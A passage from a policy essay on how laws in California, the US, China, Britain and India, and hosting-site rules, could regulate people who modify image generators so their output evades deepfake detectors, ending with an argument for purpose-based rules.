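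The California Initiative on Technology and Democracy sponsored AB 853, Consumer Reports supported it, and several industry groups opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853*. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel enforce the Act and can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A host that knowingly kept one non-compliant model online for a year could owe about $1.8 million. For 1,000 models, the theoretical total would be about $1.8 billion, so a cautious host might delete whole categories of models instead of checking each file.

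The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 regulates images rather than models. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that carry user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

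Under this law, the stranger could go to prison and the social media platform could face penalties, but the site hosting the hobbyist's add-on has no duty to remove it because the add-on isn't an intimate image. The 48-hour rule applies whether or not a detector recognizes the image as generated. However, it extends only to identical copies of a reported image, so the victim may have to report each slightly altered version.

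### China, Britain and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, come closest to a general rule for people who modify models. They require visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata. They also forbid organizations and individuals from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing those labels, or providing others with tools or services to do so. The ban has no size threshold, and an add-on made to strip a required label could plausibly count as a tool.

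Forensic evidence has a legal role in China that it lacks in Europe. When a file has no metadata label and the person posting it hasn't declared it as generated, a platform that finds other traces of generation must mark it as suspected synthetic content. A generator trained to hide those traces would evade this rule without removing any label, so the ban on label-removal tools wouldn't obviously apply to it. Chinese services may also give a user content without a visible label on request, if they make the user responsible for labelling it and keep records for at least six months. These conditions tie an unlabelled picture to an accountable person, but only when a service generated it, because a home computer keeps no such record.

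Britain has concentrated on sexual imagery. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent and of asking somebody else to make one. A person could therefore commit a crime before posting anything. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced the same year, proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for child sexual abuse material. Its definition of a generator includes information in electronic form, such as a LoRA file, and the offence covers adapting, which is what a modifier does, so the wording avoids the European argument over components and systems.

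India's amended IT rules, which took effect in February 2026, mainly address online services. A service that lets people create synthetic media has to label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier, and it may not let users remove them. These rules might cover a hobbyist who runs a web generator, but they much less obviously apply to one who only uploads a model file.

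### What hosting sites prohibit

Hosting sites' own rules often prohibit more than the law does. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models that depict real people, including non-sexual ones, though such models had helped attract users for years. Wang, Xu and Lin took the categories of harm for their survey from hosting sites' policies, and detector evasion wasn't among them. A site could still remove the hobbyist's add-on as a tool for deception if its description advertised it as one.

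When a site bans a model, it removes the model from its search results and download counts, which matters for casual users. The ban doesn't remove copies on other sites, and many of the harmful models in the same survey had such copies.

Sites also have trouble telling what a file does. A LoRA file contains only numbers, and the uploader chooses its name and sample pictures. A moderator can recognize a celebrity in the samples but can't see that the LoRA helps a generator evade detectors. To check, the site would have to generate a few hundred pictures with and without the LoRA and run both sets through several detectors. Sites could afford to do this for their most popular files, but the results would be hard to act on because ordinary photorealistic LoRAs can lower detection rates by accident.

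### Comparing the points of control

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, since no study has measured them side by side.

| Point of control | Reach | Cost to legitimate research | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the generator | All copies that keep the developer's safeguards and marks | Moderate, and high if the rules discourage open releases | Good for known companies, but nil for copies already downloaded |
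| Modifier | Everyone who trains an add-on | High if the rule covers ordinary fine-tuning | Poor, because many modifiers are anonymous or abroad |
| Model host | Shared add-ons, including anonymous ones | Moderate, and high if hosts delete whole categories | Good for a few large sites, weaker once files move |
| Platform that carries the pictures | Posts from any generator, including private ones | Low | Good for large platforms, but it depends on complaints or detection |
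| End use | Fraud, abuse and other specific harms by any method | Low | Depends on identifying the person, usually after the harm |

Developers are the easiest to find, and rules for them cover most output because most users never change a model. These rules do nothing about people who deliberately remove a mark or safeguard.

Regulating shared add-ons is most practical through the sites that host them. Regulators can deal with a handful of large sites instead of many thousands of uploaders, and the sites already moderate what they carry. But deleting an evasive generator makes detection harder, because people who already have it keep using it while defenders lose their easiest source of training examples. A host could preserve that source by giving a copy to vetted detector developers before taking the file down.

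Rules for platforms and end uses have the advantage of applying however an image was made, whether with a specially trained generator, a photo-editing tool or a service abroad. For sexual imagery, enforcement starts with complaints, so evading detectors barely weakens it. Victims of political deception or fraud may not realize that anything is fake, so platforms rely more on their classifiers, and laws against these uses can be enforced only after someone discovers the fake.

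### Whether to regulate small modifiers

The best argument for regulating modifiers is that they deliberately train a generator against a detector's score, and those who publish the result can help many others evade detection. The original developer didn't choose this, and the host probably doesn't know about it. It also seems odd for the law to hold a company responsible for its generator's output while an individual who alters the same generator, and may have more users, has no duties because the upload was only a component.

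A regulator would struggle to apply such a duty broadly. Civitai trained roughly 870,000 LoRAs in a month, according to Runpod. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 145,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 900 full-time staff. Reviewing only a tenth of them would still take about 90 people, and nearly all of the files would be for drawing styles and cartoon characters.

Defining the offence is harder still. A rule based on method could forbid training on a detector's score, but it would have covered Ye and colleagues, who wanted more realistic pictures, and Cao and colleagues, who wanted a better detector. A new rule could exclude work done solely for scientific research, as the AI Act does, but that might not protect hobbyists and small companies, who often do useful testing without an institution behind them. A rule based on effect could forbid add-ons that lower detection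 rates. That would catch people who had only improved a generator's skin tones, and the legality of their work might change whenever somebody released a new detector.

A rule based on purpose avoids most of this. China's ban on tools for removing labels and the proposed British offence for child abuse generators both take this form. A similar rule for detectors might forbid people to supply or advertise a model as a means of passing generated media off as real. It would not restrict research or ordinary fine-tuning, and it would mainly affect sellers, who have to tell customers what their product does. The most likely targets would be commercial humanizers, which have websites and bank accounts. The rule might restrict more than lawmakers intend, because some people use humanizers after a detector has wrongly flagged their work, and a law against evading detectors would leave them dependent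 on tools with known false positives.

Such a rule would not cover people who keep an evasive generator private, or sellers who call one "extra realistic" without saying that it evades detectors. Defenders also find it hardest to collect output from private generators. Rules for modifiers would therefore work best on public, advertised models, which detectors can already catch up with. The main benefit would be to keep those models away from casual users during the weeks before detectors catch up.
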